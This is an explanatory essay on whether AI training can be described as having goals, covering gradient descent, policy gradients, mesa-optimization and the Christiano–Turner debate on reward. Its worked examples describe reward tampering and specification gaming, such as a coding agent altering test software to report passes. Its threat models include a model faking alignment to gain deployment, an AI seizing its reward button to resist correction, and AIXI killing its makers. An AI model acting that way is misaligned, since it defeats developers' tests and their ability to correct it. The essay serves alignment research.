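# Does gradient descent want anything? The debate over describing AI training as an agent with goals

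## What gradient descent does and what people say it wants

Gradient descent is the procedure that trains nearly all modern neural networks. It changes a network's weights, the many adjustable numbers inside it, in small steps to reduce the network's errors on training data. The core of the procedure fits on one line of arithmetic, but people who work with it still use words like "want" and "try" to describe both the procedure and the networks it produces.

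Even beginners' lessons describe training in terms of wants. Sanderson and Pullen (2017), in *What is backpropagation really doing?*, explain how a network learns to read handwritten digits by describing what an output neuron "wants" and the "desire" of each training example. They warn that a network adjusted only to suit a picture of a 2 would be "incentivized" to call every picture a 2. Specialists talk the same way. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger says gradient descent wants "to put most of its effort" into a network's knowledge of the world. A 2022 post by Quintin Pope, listed on LessWrong's *Gradient Descent* page, is titled "Hypothesis: gradient descent prefers general circuits". *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's guide, says that reinforcement learning "does not care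 which part of the reward it maximizes".

Most of these writers probably wouldn't defend the words literally. Sanderson and Pullen stop to say that an untrained network isn't really "thinking" about a 2. The argument is over whether the shorthand makes its users better or worse at predicting what training will produce, and that depends on what gradient descent does.

### The update rule

In *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* (2021), Cotra describes training as a search over programs. Once a network's layout is fixed, each setting of its weights gives a different program for turning inputs into outputs. Her example has ten weights, but the largest networks in regular use at the time had hundreds of billions.

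Training compares settings using the loss, a number computed from the network's outputs that is lower when the outputs are better. For the digit reader, Sanderson and Pullen take the difference between each output and the output the trainer wanted, square the differences, add up the squares for each picture, and average the sums over tens of thousands of pictures.

The gradient is the list of slopes of this loss, one for each weight. A slope is the rate at which the loss changes when one weight goes up slightly and all the others stay put. Nerrise (2026), in *An Exercise in Backpropagation*, a Stanford teaching text, describes the gradient as the guide to adjusting each weight so as to reduce the loss. In the digit reader the list has 13,002 entries, and if one entry is 3.2 and another 0.1, the loss is 32 times as sensitive to the weight with the larger entry. The update is then:

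new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The minus sign is there because the gradient points uphill. In practice, engineers compute the gradient on a small random batch of data at each step, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They often use refinements such as Adam and AdamW, which a tutorial at the machine learning conference ICML (2026) lists as descendants of SGD.

Suppose a network has a single weight w and the loss is (w − 3)². The loss is lowest, at zero, when w is 3, and its slope is 2(w − 3). If w starts at 0, the loss is 9 and the slope is −6. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step gives 1.08 and the one after that 1.464. Each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance, so the weight approaches 3 without reaching it.

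Lecture slides from NYU show how to find the same slope by breaking the same function into three steps, which are flipping the sign of the weight, adding 3, and squaring the result. Each step has a simple slope, and multiplying the three slopes gives 2w − 6. Backpropagation does this for a real network, working from the output back through the layers to calculate how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. Researchers call this credit assignment.

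The number 3 appears in the loss but not in the update, which receives only the slope, −6. The rule does not evaluate the loss at 0.6 before moving there, and it stores no representation of the final state. The mathematics magazine Plus compares this to crossing hills without a map when you can feel only the ground nearby. The slope could still be called a very short-range forecast, because it describes what would happen if the weight moved a little. Cotra likens computing the gradient to trying a small step in every direction at once. But the forecast holds only near the current weight, and the rule does not check how far a step goes beyond that range.

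That gap shows up as soon as the step size changes. Here is the same loss, again from w = 0:

| Step size | w after one step | Loss | w after two steps | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.76 | 1.08 | 3.69 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 6.6 | 12.96 | −1.32 | 18.66 |

At a step size of 1.0, the weight jumps between 0 and 6 forever. At 1.1, the loss grows by 44% with every step. Plain gradient descent has no part that could detect this and slow the process down, though anyone who took "it wants the loss to be low" literally would expect it to. Engineers have to reduce the step size themselves, and the ICML tutorial describes it as often the most sensitive setting they have to choose. Much of training's apparent purpose comes from people choosing settings under which the loss falls.

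The "desire" of a training example also translates exactly, into the slope of its loss with the sign reversed, and the update averages these across examples. If one example has loss (w − 3)² and another has loss (w − 1)², their slopes at w = 2 are −2 and +2. The average is zero, so the weight stays where it is, although neither example has its lowest loss there. Describing this as a compromise between two competing desires is harmless, but it adds nothing to the statement that the slopes cancel.

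### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and reward

Developers of language models use gradient descent in two different settings. In pretraining, the network goes through existing text and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next. The loss is 1.39 if that probability was one in four, and 0.69 if it was one in two. The text always supplies the right answer, and each update shifts probability towards it.

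In reinforcement learning, the network produces the text itself, and a function scores it. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards at once, uses the standard notation. Given a prompt x, the network assigns a probability π(y | x) to each response y, and a function R assigns the response a number R(x, y), called the reward. The network, viewed as the rule π, is called the policy. The average reward over prompts and sampled responses, J(π) = E[R(x, y)], is the expected return. Policy-gradient methods adjust the weights so that better-rewarded responses become more probable.

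Verma sorts the training that follows pretraining by its judge, meaning whatever scores the network's answers. Supervised fine-tuning has no judge, since the network imitates example answers. Preference tuning uses a learned judge as a stand-in for human taste. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program, such as a unit test or a check that an answer matches the key. In both kinds of scoring, the judge is separate from the policy (the network being trained), and the policy need not receive the score as an input.

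A reward also carries much less information than a correct text does. If an answer to a maths problem earns 0, the score doesn't show what the right answer was. One common method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. When eight attempts all fail, every reward equals the average, and the update is zero. Verma reports a run on competition mathematics, with a 32-billion-parameter model, in which roughly 70% of the steps had zero reward and zero loss for this reason. A student who wanted correct answers would have reason to try another approach after eight failures, but the update process leaves the weights unchanged.

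### Who or what would have the want

When people say that a training run wants something, the want could belong to the update process, the trained network, or the people who chose the loss or the reward. The people certainly have wants and can be asked about them. The update process has source code that can be read, which contains a rule like the one above and a number to reduce. The trained network's goals, if it has any, are harder to identify. Researchers can inspect its weights, but nobody wrote them, and inferring a goal from billions of numbers is itself a research problem.

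The sentence "training wants the model to be helpful" can mean that a company's staff want a helpful product, that the update process raises the score that raters or a reward model give to answers that seem helpful, or that the finished network aims to be helpful. The sentence doesn't distinguish between these claims, and each could be true without the next. Staff who want a helpful product may use a score that rewards flattery, and a network may produce helpful answers without aiming at anything.

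In one case from Verma's guide, people training a model on hard problems wanted correct answers. Because the model could not reach correct answers at the start, they added a small reward for good format, such as putting the final answer in a box. The format reward climbed to its maximum while accuracy stayed near zero. The updates had raised reward in the only way available, and the resulting network put wrong answers in boxes. The training curves do not settle whether that network wanted anything. Verma's account shifts quickly between the training method, the model and the people. Verma writes that reinforcement learning maximizes reward, then that the model chases the points it can reach, and, in a later case of the same kind, that the model "is not adversarial" and the failure belongs to the people who built the reward. This works well enough as advice on designing rewards, but it is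 a poor guide to what is inside the network.

Some writers specify at the outset which system they mean by the optimizer. *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent* identifies gradient descent as the optimizer in its example and calls the network the optimizer's "output artifact", which may or may not optimize anything itself.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a standard for judging claims about what a thing wants. He distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. The first works from its physics. The second relies on its design, as when people expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour they set. The third, which he called the intentional stance, treats the thing as an agent by working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation, and predicting that it will do whatever serves those desires. A chess program's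 opponent predicts its next move this way, rather than from its circuits, by assuming that it wants to win, can see the board, and will find the strong reply. For Dennett, reliable predictions of this kind justify talk of belief and desire, and we don't first have to find a hidden extra fact about "real" wanting.

By this standard, describing training in terms of wants is more useful in some cases than others, depending on whether it predicts something with less effort than the alternatives. Saying that the model will take the easiest reward available works well for Verma's format case, and it suggests the remedy he recommends, which is to reward format only when the answer is right. It works less well for the eight failed attempts. There, it is enough to say that updates strengthen whichever sampled responses scored above average, which predicts both the boxes and the stall. Similarly, in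 the toy example, "It wants w to be 3" gives the right direction at a step size of 0.1 but the wrong result at 1.1, while the rule itself gives the right result both times. Anybody can apply the rule to one weight, but nobody can apply it in their head to hundreds of billions, which is a fair reason to keep using the shorthand.

The intentional stance can also be too easy to apply. Any object fits the hypothesis that it wants to do exactly what it does, and such a hypothesis predicts nothing. This is one reason to look for a test based on the system's mechanism instead. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger named the intentional stance as one of several existing ways to define optimization, then explained that he and his co-authors had defined it mechanistically, by whether a system internally runs a search according to some objective.

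### What a network is trained on and what it pursues

The present dispute begins with *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper distinguishes a system's "purpose", the job that a designer or training process has shaped it to do, from its "goal", any objective that the system itself pursues. Every AI system has a purpose in this sense, but it may have no goal. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or the like for ones that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching.

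On this definition gradient descent is an optimizer, because it searches through settings of the weights and improves them against an objective. The definition doesn't require foresight, so gradient descent qualifies even though, as described above, it makes no forecast. The trained network may or may not be an optimizer too. An image classifier generally isn't, but a network that had learned to lay out plans and pick the one with the best predicted result would be. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". They call the criterion that training uses the base objective, and the criterion that the network uses in its own search the mesa-objective. Programmers specify only the base objective, so the mesa-objective is whatever criterion training happened to find that did well on the training data.

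In their example, an agent in a maze gets reward for reaching a door, and every door is red during training. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn identical rewards, so more of the same training can't separate them. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent might go to the door or, just as competently, to the objects. This thought experiment doesn't estimate how likely either outcome is, but it shows that the training rewards alone don't determine which one will happen.

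In the essay *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), Mikulik concludes that it is not generally true that a reinforcement learning policy optimizes for its reward. He uses "utility" loosely to mean whatever goal a system pursues. He argues partly by analogy with evolution, which selected humans for replication. Humans nonetheless care about families and legacies, and most show no interest in donating gametes. Hubinger and colleagues, Mikulik among them, use the same comparison but caution that it would not survive close scrutiny.

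A policy picks each action without access to the reward, which training uses only afterwards, to change the policy between actions. Mikulik infers that the reward function cannot be the policy's objective, since nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. This is too strong, because people can pursue things they have no direct access to, such as a good name after death, by having an idea of them. A policy could likewise contain a representation of its reward and aim at that. Mikulik partly grants this when he says that the best one can hope for is a learned objective that represents the reward accurately. His argument still supports a weaker but important claim, that if a network aims at reward, this is a fact about its weights, and the existence of a reward function in the training code does not establish it.

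Mikulik also thought one could identify a system's objective either by inferring it from behaviour, much as Dennett would, or by looking inside the system for the algorithm. He preferred to look inside, but conceded that nobody had yet made the idea of an internal goal precise. He read "optimiser" as a metaphor for goal-directedness, in the way that people call humans optimisers. The joint paper's definition is stricter, and humans might not meet it if no part of the brain holds an explicit objective function.

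In the terms Hubinger and colleagues used in 2019, the people training a network have an intended goal, the training process has a base objective, and the network may have a mesa-objective. Outer alignment is the work of closing the gap between the intended goal and the base objective, and inner alignment is the work of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. These terms leave open what goal, if any, the network has, but they still describe reward as an objective. Alex Turner's 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", which cites Mikulik's essay, led to a dispute over that description too.

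## The case for saying that training aims at low loss or high reward

In 2022 Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, wrote a long reply to Turner's essay. He argued that if gradient descent could produce either of two networks, A or B, and A has the lower loss, that alone is a strong reason to expect A. Gradient descent can get stuck before it reaches the lower loss, and so might produce B, but in his view the mere possibility doesn't cancel the reason to expect A.

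Christiano applied the same reasoning to reward. A policy that understands the world well could choose the actions it predicts will complete the task, or the actions it predicts will lead to reward. These are usually the same actions. When they differ, perhaps because a rater likes confident answers or a test contains a mistake, the policy that chooses by predicted reward scores higher. Christiano therefore expected gradient descent to favour that policy. He didn't think the policy first had to find a dramatic opportunity, such as a way to seize the computer that scores it. Unless developers make the reward match the task perfectly, small mismatches occur in ordinary training, and each one gives the policy that pursues reward a slight advantage.

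A toy calculation shows how a slight edge could add up. Let p be the share of attempts in which a policy reasons about what will earn reward. If its average reward is a on those attempts and b on the others, its expected return is J = p·a + (1 − p)·b. Suppose a single adjustable number θ sets the share, through the S-shaped formula p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The slope of the return is then:

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(a − b)

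Training on reward moves θ in the direction of this slope, so p grows whenever a is larger than b. If a were 0.95, b were 0.90 and the step size were 1, p would rise from 1% to 50% in about 2,200 updates. Starting from 0.1%, it would take about 20,000 updates to reach 50%, and if p is exactly zero, it never changes.

Varied training could speed this up. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, give a fuller version of the selection argument, in which computations inside a network gain influence when the behaviour they cause earns reward. A general habit of working out what the grader will reward can gain influence from every kind of task, rather than just one. They compare this to language models, which learn general patterns of text more than they memorize passages, because the patterns help in more places. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*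 adds that reward is a simple goal. A policy with this goal can pursue reward directly, without first reasoning that reward would serve some other aim.

The argument depends on a being larger than b, which is its weakest point. Reasoning about the grader takes time, and it may not increase reward on a task the policy already does well. Mallen and Shlegeris themselves note that habits fitted to a particular context are faster. If those habits also earn more reward, p falls under the same formula.

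### The GPT-3 example

One possible objection is that if updates only strengthen what a network already does, they can't strengthen reasoning about reward in a network that does none.

Christiano answered with the example of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Its weights began as random numbers, so at first it had no thoughts about the meaning of words. If the same objection were right, it could never have acquired any and would have learned only statistical associations between words. Christiano thought GPT-3 had clearly learned more than that. So the fact that a network isn't already thinking about reward doesn't show that it never will.

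Such a change could lower the loss on a text like "Maria lent Tom her umbrella, so the one who got wet was". Both names have just appeared, and word associations give little reason to prefer either. A network that keeps track of who has the umbrella can raise the probability of "Maria" from 0.5 to 0.9, which cuts the loss on that word from 0.69 to 0.11. The network can learn to do this gradually, because any partial computation that shifts the probability a little the right way lowers the loss a little, and gradient descent can build on it. The argument depends only on the claim that GPT-3 acquired a useful kind of processing it had lacked. That is a weaker claim than saying GPT-3 thinks about meaning, which some people would deny.

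Turner pointed out a gap in this comparison. In pretraining, the text always supplies the right next word, even when the network gave that word a low probability. In reinforcement learning, the updates work only on responses that the policy happened to produce. If it never produces a response based on reasoning about reward, the data contain no example of that reasoning to reinforce. GPT-3 is therefore good evidence against the general claim that gradient descent can't create new kinds of thinking, but weaker evidence about how often reinforcement learning will create reasoning about reward.

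The gap matters less for today's language models than it did for the agents people had in mind in 2022. Today's models are trained on enormous amounts of text before reinforcement learning, including a lot about exams, graders and rewards, so they already have the concept of reward. OpenAI now uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

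### Predicting the end without the path

Christiano's argument helps predict where training will end up, but gives little information about the route. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founding writers on AI alignment, has long defended predictions of this kind. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2026) describes optimization as a viewpoint that people take on a process. The viewpoint is useful when the outcome is easier to predict by supposing that something forced it towards a target than by following the steps. For example, anyone who plays chess against Magnus Carlsen can predict that he will win, even though hardly anyone can predict his next move.

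In his older essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will reach the airport, and he would be just as confident if they started from any other house in the city. He only needs to know that the friend wants to get him there, can plan a route and knows the streets. His belief has content because the car could end up somewhere else.

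Predictions like this can work even where there is no mind. One reader of the essay gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. You can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people walk in. Yudkowsky makes the same point about natural selection, which produces efficient replicators although nobody can predict the next organism. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, he calls this kind of description an approximation, because neither evolution nor a human being has fully consistent preferences. He also says that an agent "prefers" an outcome if it models what could happen and chooses by its ranking of the results, whereas natural selection has only an "implicit preference". Gradient descent would have an implicit preference for low loss in this sense, which does not imply that it thinks.

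Yudkowsky also proposes a way to measure how much optimization a result shows. The measure is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach the probability that a random try would do at least as well. A one-in-a-million result comes to 19.9 bits. Random guessing would label 100 handwritten digits correctly once in 10^100 tries, so a network that gets all 100 right shows about 332 bits. The number doesn't describe how the result was produced.

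Yudkowsky's own contrast case makes it harder to apply this view to training. He writes that to predict how far a ball will roll down a complicated mountain, you do better to follow its local path until it falls into a pit. Assuming that it will steer around the pits gives the wrong answer. Gradient descent is much closer to the ball than to Carlsen, because each step depends on the slope at the current point. Treating low loss as a target still has some use, since engineers expect the loss to fall over a long run without knowing what the final weights will be. But it doesn't support a prediction that training will find the lowest possible loss.

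### What "Reward is enough" asserts

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a paper by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, makes the boldest claim about reward from within reinforcement learning. It hypothesises that intelligence, along with abilities such as perception, language and planning, "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". That is, these abilities can be explained by how they help an agent collect reward from its surroundings. For example, a squirrel whose single reward is for keeping its hunger down has to recognise nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them, and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. The paper's main example from AI is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. It learned to play good openings and to balance influence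 against territory without being rewarded specifically for either.

The reward-is-enough hypothesis differs from the older reward hypothesis, the idea that rewards can express every goal. Silver and colleagues ask which abilities develop when an agent pursues any one reward. They separately conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error in rich environments will in practice develop general intelligence. They don't guarantee how much experience this would take, and they accept that one could construct environments in which learning fails. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, rejects the reward-is-enough hypothesis and argues that reward maximisation can't explain many of these abilities, including language and imitation.

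The hypothesis supports Christiano's conclusion less than its title suggests. Silver and colleagues start with an agent that is good at maximising reward and work out what else that agent must be able to do. They say that the hypothesis is agnostic about the nature of the agent, so it can't show that a network trained on reward has reward as its goal.

They also use "agent" to mean something larger than a policy. Their learning agent receives the reward as an observation and keeps adjusting its behaviour in response, so it includes the learning process. After training, a language model normally does neither. "It maximises reward" could therefore be true of the network and the update process together but false of the network alone.

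### The researchers are part of the process

One reply to Turner's essay also took the researchers' goals into account. Capabilities researchers, who work on making AI systems more capable, certainly have goals, and one is to build systems that get high reward. A high score in one game isn't enough for them, since an ordinary hand-written program could often achieve that. They also want methods that use little data and computing power and work in many games without redesign. When an algorithm stops improving well below the reward it could have reached, they change it or drop it.

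The case is stronger if "training" includes the people who run it, because they supply much of what the update rule lacks. An engineer who sees the loss explode can lower the step size, and one who sees every answer fail can switch to easier problems. Someone who says that "training will find a way to get the reward" may therefore be right about the next six months of work in the laboratory, even if the next hundred updates fail to raise the reward.

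The developers of Dreamer, a reinforcement learning method, worked hard to make it reach high reward in many settings. The reply predicted that an agent trained with Dreamer to find cheese in a maze would therefore look more like a reward maximizer than an agent trained by researchers who needed only a policy good enough to study. Turner doubted that this pressure from developers is strong enough to produce policies that care about reward.

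Mallen and Shlegeris point out that before developers decide whether to release a model, they test it in ways that its training didn't cover. They might, for example, credibly offer it a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that cares only about reward would accept, and the developers would then try to train that behavior out of it. When the developers' tests and decisions are counted as part of the process, it selects for what they measure and approve of, and the training reward is only one part of that.

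### Asking what a perfect optimizer would do

The most practical use of goal talk comes before training starts. Developers can ask what a perfect optimizer of their objective would produce, that is, a system that finds the highest-scoring behaviour, however strange. If they don't want that result, they have found a flaw in the objective without training anything.

Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a reward of +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it studies tides, quarries new pebbles, persuades people to help and builds a corporation. They meant this as evidence that almost any reward could lead to intelligence, since even a trivial one could require many abilities. A safety researcher would notice that the agent gets no reward for anything except pebbles, so it gets none for preserving whatever stands on the land it wants to quarry.

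Coding tasks show the method in more detail. Suppose a model has to write a function that gives the number of days in February for any year, and its reward is the number of tests passed out of ten. Each test checks one year. The person who wrote the tests made a mistake and entered 29 days for 1900, which had 28, because a century year is a leap year only if it divides by 400. None of the other nine tests uses a century year. Here is how four possible programs would score:

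| Program | Tests passed | Years it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the real calendar rule | 9 | All |
| Treats every fourth year as a leap year | 10 | All except years such as 1800, 1900 and 2100 |
| Stores the ten expected answers and nothing else | 10 | Nine |
| Alters the test software so that it always reports a pass | 10 | Possibly none |

The correct program earns the least reward. Storing the answers is specification gaming, or scoring well through a solution nobody intended. Altering the test software is reward tampering. A perfect optimizer of this reward would be indifferent between those two solutions and the fourth-year rule, and would choose any of the three over the correct program.

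The developers can repair each flaw. If they correct the 1900 test, the correct program scores ten and the fourth-year rule fails that test. Choosing new test years for every attempt makes the stored answers useless, and running the tests on a machine the program can't write to prevents the tampering. After each repair, the developers can ask the question again.

Mallen and Shlegeris use a similar case, a coding agent whose reward combines tests passed with a score from a reward model, a network that stands in for human judgement. An agent that wants only to pass the correct tests would get more reward if it also passed the erroneous tests and pleased the reward model. Besides fixing the reward, they suggest changing the instructions. If the instructions are explicitly to pass every test, including the erroneous ones, then following them no longer conflicts with getting the reward.

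The perfect-optimizer test can raise false alarms. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish reinforcement learning without learning some hacks that would have increased their reward, because the models never tried those hacks. This corresponds to p being zero in the toy calculation.

The test can also miss real problems. In the red-door maze, a perfect optimizer would go to a door of any colour, so the test would find no flaw in the reward, but a trained network might still head for red objects. A flaw found this way is still a good reason to fix the objective, but finding none is weak evidence that the trained network will be safe.

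### What the view does not claim

Christiano presented his argument as a strong presumption, not a theorem. He agreed with Turner that gradient descent won't find the best possible policy, and that a policy trained by reinforcement learning is probably not purely an optimizer of anything. Mallen and Shlegeris are similarly careful with the word "motivation". In their model, they use it to predict what an AI will do from its inputs, and they make no claim about whether any part of the network is structured like a motive or a belief.

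The selection argument doesn't single out reward as the goal, either. Mallen and Shlegeris find that in their basic model, three kinds of motivation could all earn the highest possible score. An AI might want reward or something close to it. It might want something else in the distant future, and collect reward so that developers will deploy it and leave it with influence. Or it might have many narrow habits that together cover every situation in training. These systems could behave alike until deployment and then act very differently.

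To judge which of these motivations is likely, Mallen and Shlegeris use a method they compare to Bayesian reasoning, in which a person starts with prior probabilities and adjusts them as evidence comes in. Here the evidence is how well a motivation scores in training. The priors include what the network learned in pretraining, how simple a motivation is to represent, and how quickly the network can act on it. A motivation that scores slightly below the maximum can therefore still be the most likely result, and this may be true of the motivation the developers intended. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says the most important thing missing from the model is reflection, in which an AI deliberates about its own motivations and may change them.

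## The case that reward is not the optimization target

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, July 2022) argues against the belief that trained agents try to maximize reward. Turner says he still held that belief during his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning. The essay grew out of conversations with Quintin Pope, who kept questioning that belief.

Turner argued against the expectation that training will produce a "reward optimizer", a system that collects a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over the task when it cannot have both. Suppose a reward optimizer normally gets reward for eating pizza. Given a choice between the reward without the pizza and the pizza without the reward, it takes the reward. The definition covers only choices, so a system can meet it without representing reward internally or searching for ways to get it. This makes the test quite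 different from the one Hubinger and colleagues used for an optimizer.

In December 2025 Turner divided his argument into three claims. The first is that reward isn't a policy's target merely by definition, and reading the training algorithm is enough to settle it. The second is that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals, which depends on how people choose those functions. The third is a prediction that systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily optimize the reward signal. Only experiments can settle the prediction, and Turner says the other two claims would hold even if it proved false.

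### Where reward enters the update

In their simplest form, called REINFORCE, policy-gradient methods change the weights after an action by this rule:

new weights = old weights + step size × reward × gradient of log π(a | s)

Here s is the situation, a is the action the policy took, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to that action. The gradient of log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make the action more probable. PPO, a widely used method, builds on the same idea.

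Take a policy with two actions, left and right. It gives each a score, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax formula, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. If the logits are equal, each action has a probability of 0.5. Suppose the policy goes left. The slope of log π with respect to the left logit is one minus the probability of going left, or 0.5, and with respect to the right logit it is −0.5. With a reward of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the left logit rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the right logit falls by the same amount. Other rewards change the result in proportion:

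| Reward for going left | Change in the left logit | New probability of going left |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.05 | 47.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | +0.05 | 52.5% |
| 2 | +0.10 | 55.0% |

Reward here only multiplies a change to the weights. The network needs the state s as an input but not the reward, as Mikulik had pointed out, so a programmer could remove the reward calculation after training without changing the policy's choices.

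The same arithmetic shows why so many people describe reinforcement learning as reward maximization. Suppose going left earns 1 and going right earns 0. The policy goes left half the time, so the left logit rises by 0.025 per attempt on average. That equals the step size times 0.25, the slope of the expected return J. On average, then, the updates move the policy towards higher reward. The standard textbook, by Sutton and Barto, defines reinforcement learning as learning how to act so as to maximize a numerical reward signal. That is a fair description of the algorithm, but Turner objects to applying it to the network that the algorithm produces.

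Turner found that prominent people do carry it over. In a retrospective on the essay, he recounts a talk that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, gave at an alignment workshop on the claim that reinforcement learning agents will maximize reward. Bengio was incredulous when Turner disagreed. One reader suggested that the two had talked past each other, with Bengio describing what training searches for and Turner describing what the finished policy does. Turner replied that Bengio had clearly meant trained policies in new situations, although he later seemed to retreat from this. Only Turner's side of the exchange is on record there.

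*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, the 2023 reply that stressed the researchers' own goals, accepts a narrower form of Turner's position: a trained policy doesn't necessarily act to maximize the reward function. This claim about definitions is correct, but it leaves open that a policy might do so anyway. Olli Järviniemi reviewed Turner's essay on LessWrong and ranked it among the best posts of its year, praising it for refuting people who treat reward maximization as true by design. He later added that his review had made it too easy to conclude that reward-seeking is unlikely, and that he thinks various forms of it are very likely.

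### The same action for different reasons

A slightly larger example shows what the update can and can't distinguish. Suppose a robot decides whether to pick up an object, and its logit for picking it up is:

w₁ × (the object looks like trash) + w₂ × (picking it up will probably earn reward)

Each bracket is 1 if the network computes that the statement inside it is true, and 0 otherwise. The logit for leaving the object alone stays at 0. Both weights start at 0, so at first the robot picks objects up half the time.

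The agent picks up a crisp packet and earns a reward of 1. If its network recognised trash but didn't predict the reward, only w₁ rises, by 0.05. If its network predicted the reward without recognising trash, only w₂ rises, by the same amount. In each case, the update strengthens the computation that led to the action. If the network did both, both weights rise by 0.05, and nothing in the update identifies either computation as the real cause of the action.

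Turner illustrated the point with a person eating pizza. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite. The person might have thought, for example, that seeing friends would be fun, that the pizza shop was nearby, and that a slice close to the mouth was for biting, none of which is about reward. If the person had been thinking that the pizza would be very rewarding, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too, and enough repetition could produce someone who cares mainly about reward. Turner accepts that this can happen but denies that reward creates such thoughts automatically.

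Turner's pizza example supports his case less than it first appears to. In a footnote, he guesses that most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure were the brain's reward signal, most people would be choosing as a reward optimizer does, at least in this case. Turner says he doesn't think pleasure and reward are the same and doesn't know how they are related. He also regards people who strongly value reward as the best remaining evidence that AI systems could too.

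His other main example replaces the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", to remove the suggestion of something pleasant. A trainer presses a cognition-updater button whenever an AI puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to this, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. Later the AI learns what the button does and considers pressing it. It can predict that doing so would make it press the button more in future, which wouldn't put any trash away. Since its decisions come from computations about trash, Turner sees no reason for it to press. Pope remarked that the AI would probably still want control of the button, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it didn't endorse, but he classed this as seeking power rather than reward.

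Renaming reward guards against careless arguments, because anyone who predicts that an AI will seize the button now has to explain why. But it isn't evidence that the AI won't. The new name is slanted too, since "cognition-updater" sounds like something nobody could want, yet people plainly want drugs that change their future wants. The example also starts from an AI that already cares about trash and has no interest in the button. The dispute is about whether training produces that AI or one in which both weights have grown.

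### Why the convergence theorems do not settle it

Some algorithms provably end with a policy that gets the most reward possible. Turner's example is value iteration, which keeps a table of how much future reward is available from each state. Each sweep through the table gives every state the value of the best state next to it, reduced a little for the delay.

Suppose one state gives a single reward of 100, it lies four moves from home, and each move of delay reduces the value by a tenth. The first sweep puts 100 in that state's entry. The second puts 90 in its neighbour's, the next two put 81 and 72.9 in the entries closer to home, and the fifth puts 65.61 in home's. A policy that follows the table will head for the distant state unless another option is worth more than 65.61. This holds even if the agent has never been there, because the sweeps cover every entry.

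Turner points out that if people learned this way, enough sweeps would send a person to the other side of the world for cocaine, if taking it would be extremely rewarding and there were none anywhere else. Human learning doesn't force anyone to do this. The theorems assume that the algorithm covers every state and action. No agent in the real world can do that, and an AI that tried everything at least once would soon destroy itself.

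This objection still applies to a softmax policy, even though such a policy gives every action some probability. A plan made of 20 unusual steps, each with a probability of 1%, comes up once in 10^40 attempts, and the update can't strengthen it until it does. When a rare action does come up, its probability can rise abruptly. Under the two-action rule above, an action with a one-in-a-million chance and a reward of 100 would jump to a probability of about 99.8% after a single update. PPO is designed to restrain jumps of this size, but the example shows why Turner advises trainers to keep the reward button out of an AI's reach until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do.

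He makes an exception for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that plans explicitly to maximize reward. He expects AIXI to kill its makers and take control of its reward under almost any reward function. He doesn't think this matters in practice because, as far as he knows, no real training method gets closer to AIXI as it improves.

Turner is right that the theorems don't show that practical training must produce a reward optimizer, but it might still produce one. The figure of 10^40 applies to a policy that finds its plans by chance. A policy that can reason may put the 20 steps together deliberately, and then it is about as likely to produce the plan as to have the idea behind it.

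### Whether reward functions represent goals

A utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are, while a reward, in the rule above, sets how strongly to reinforce what has just happened. A trainer can have good reason to choose different numbers for the two. Verma's small reward for boxed answers is an example, since nobody wanted the boxes for their own sake. Turner cites this practice, known as reward shaping, as the clearest counterexample to the idea that rewards encode what the trainer ultimately prefers.

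*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that reading such numbers as goals can go badly wrong. The paper distinguishes terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which they want as a means to something else. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She might like the taste of vegetables, or she might dislike them and eat them for her health. In the first case, an AI assistant should cook vegetables more often. In the second, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

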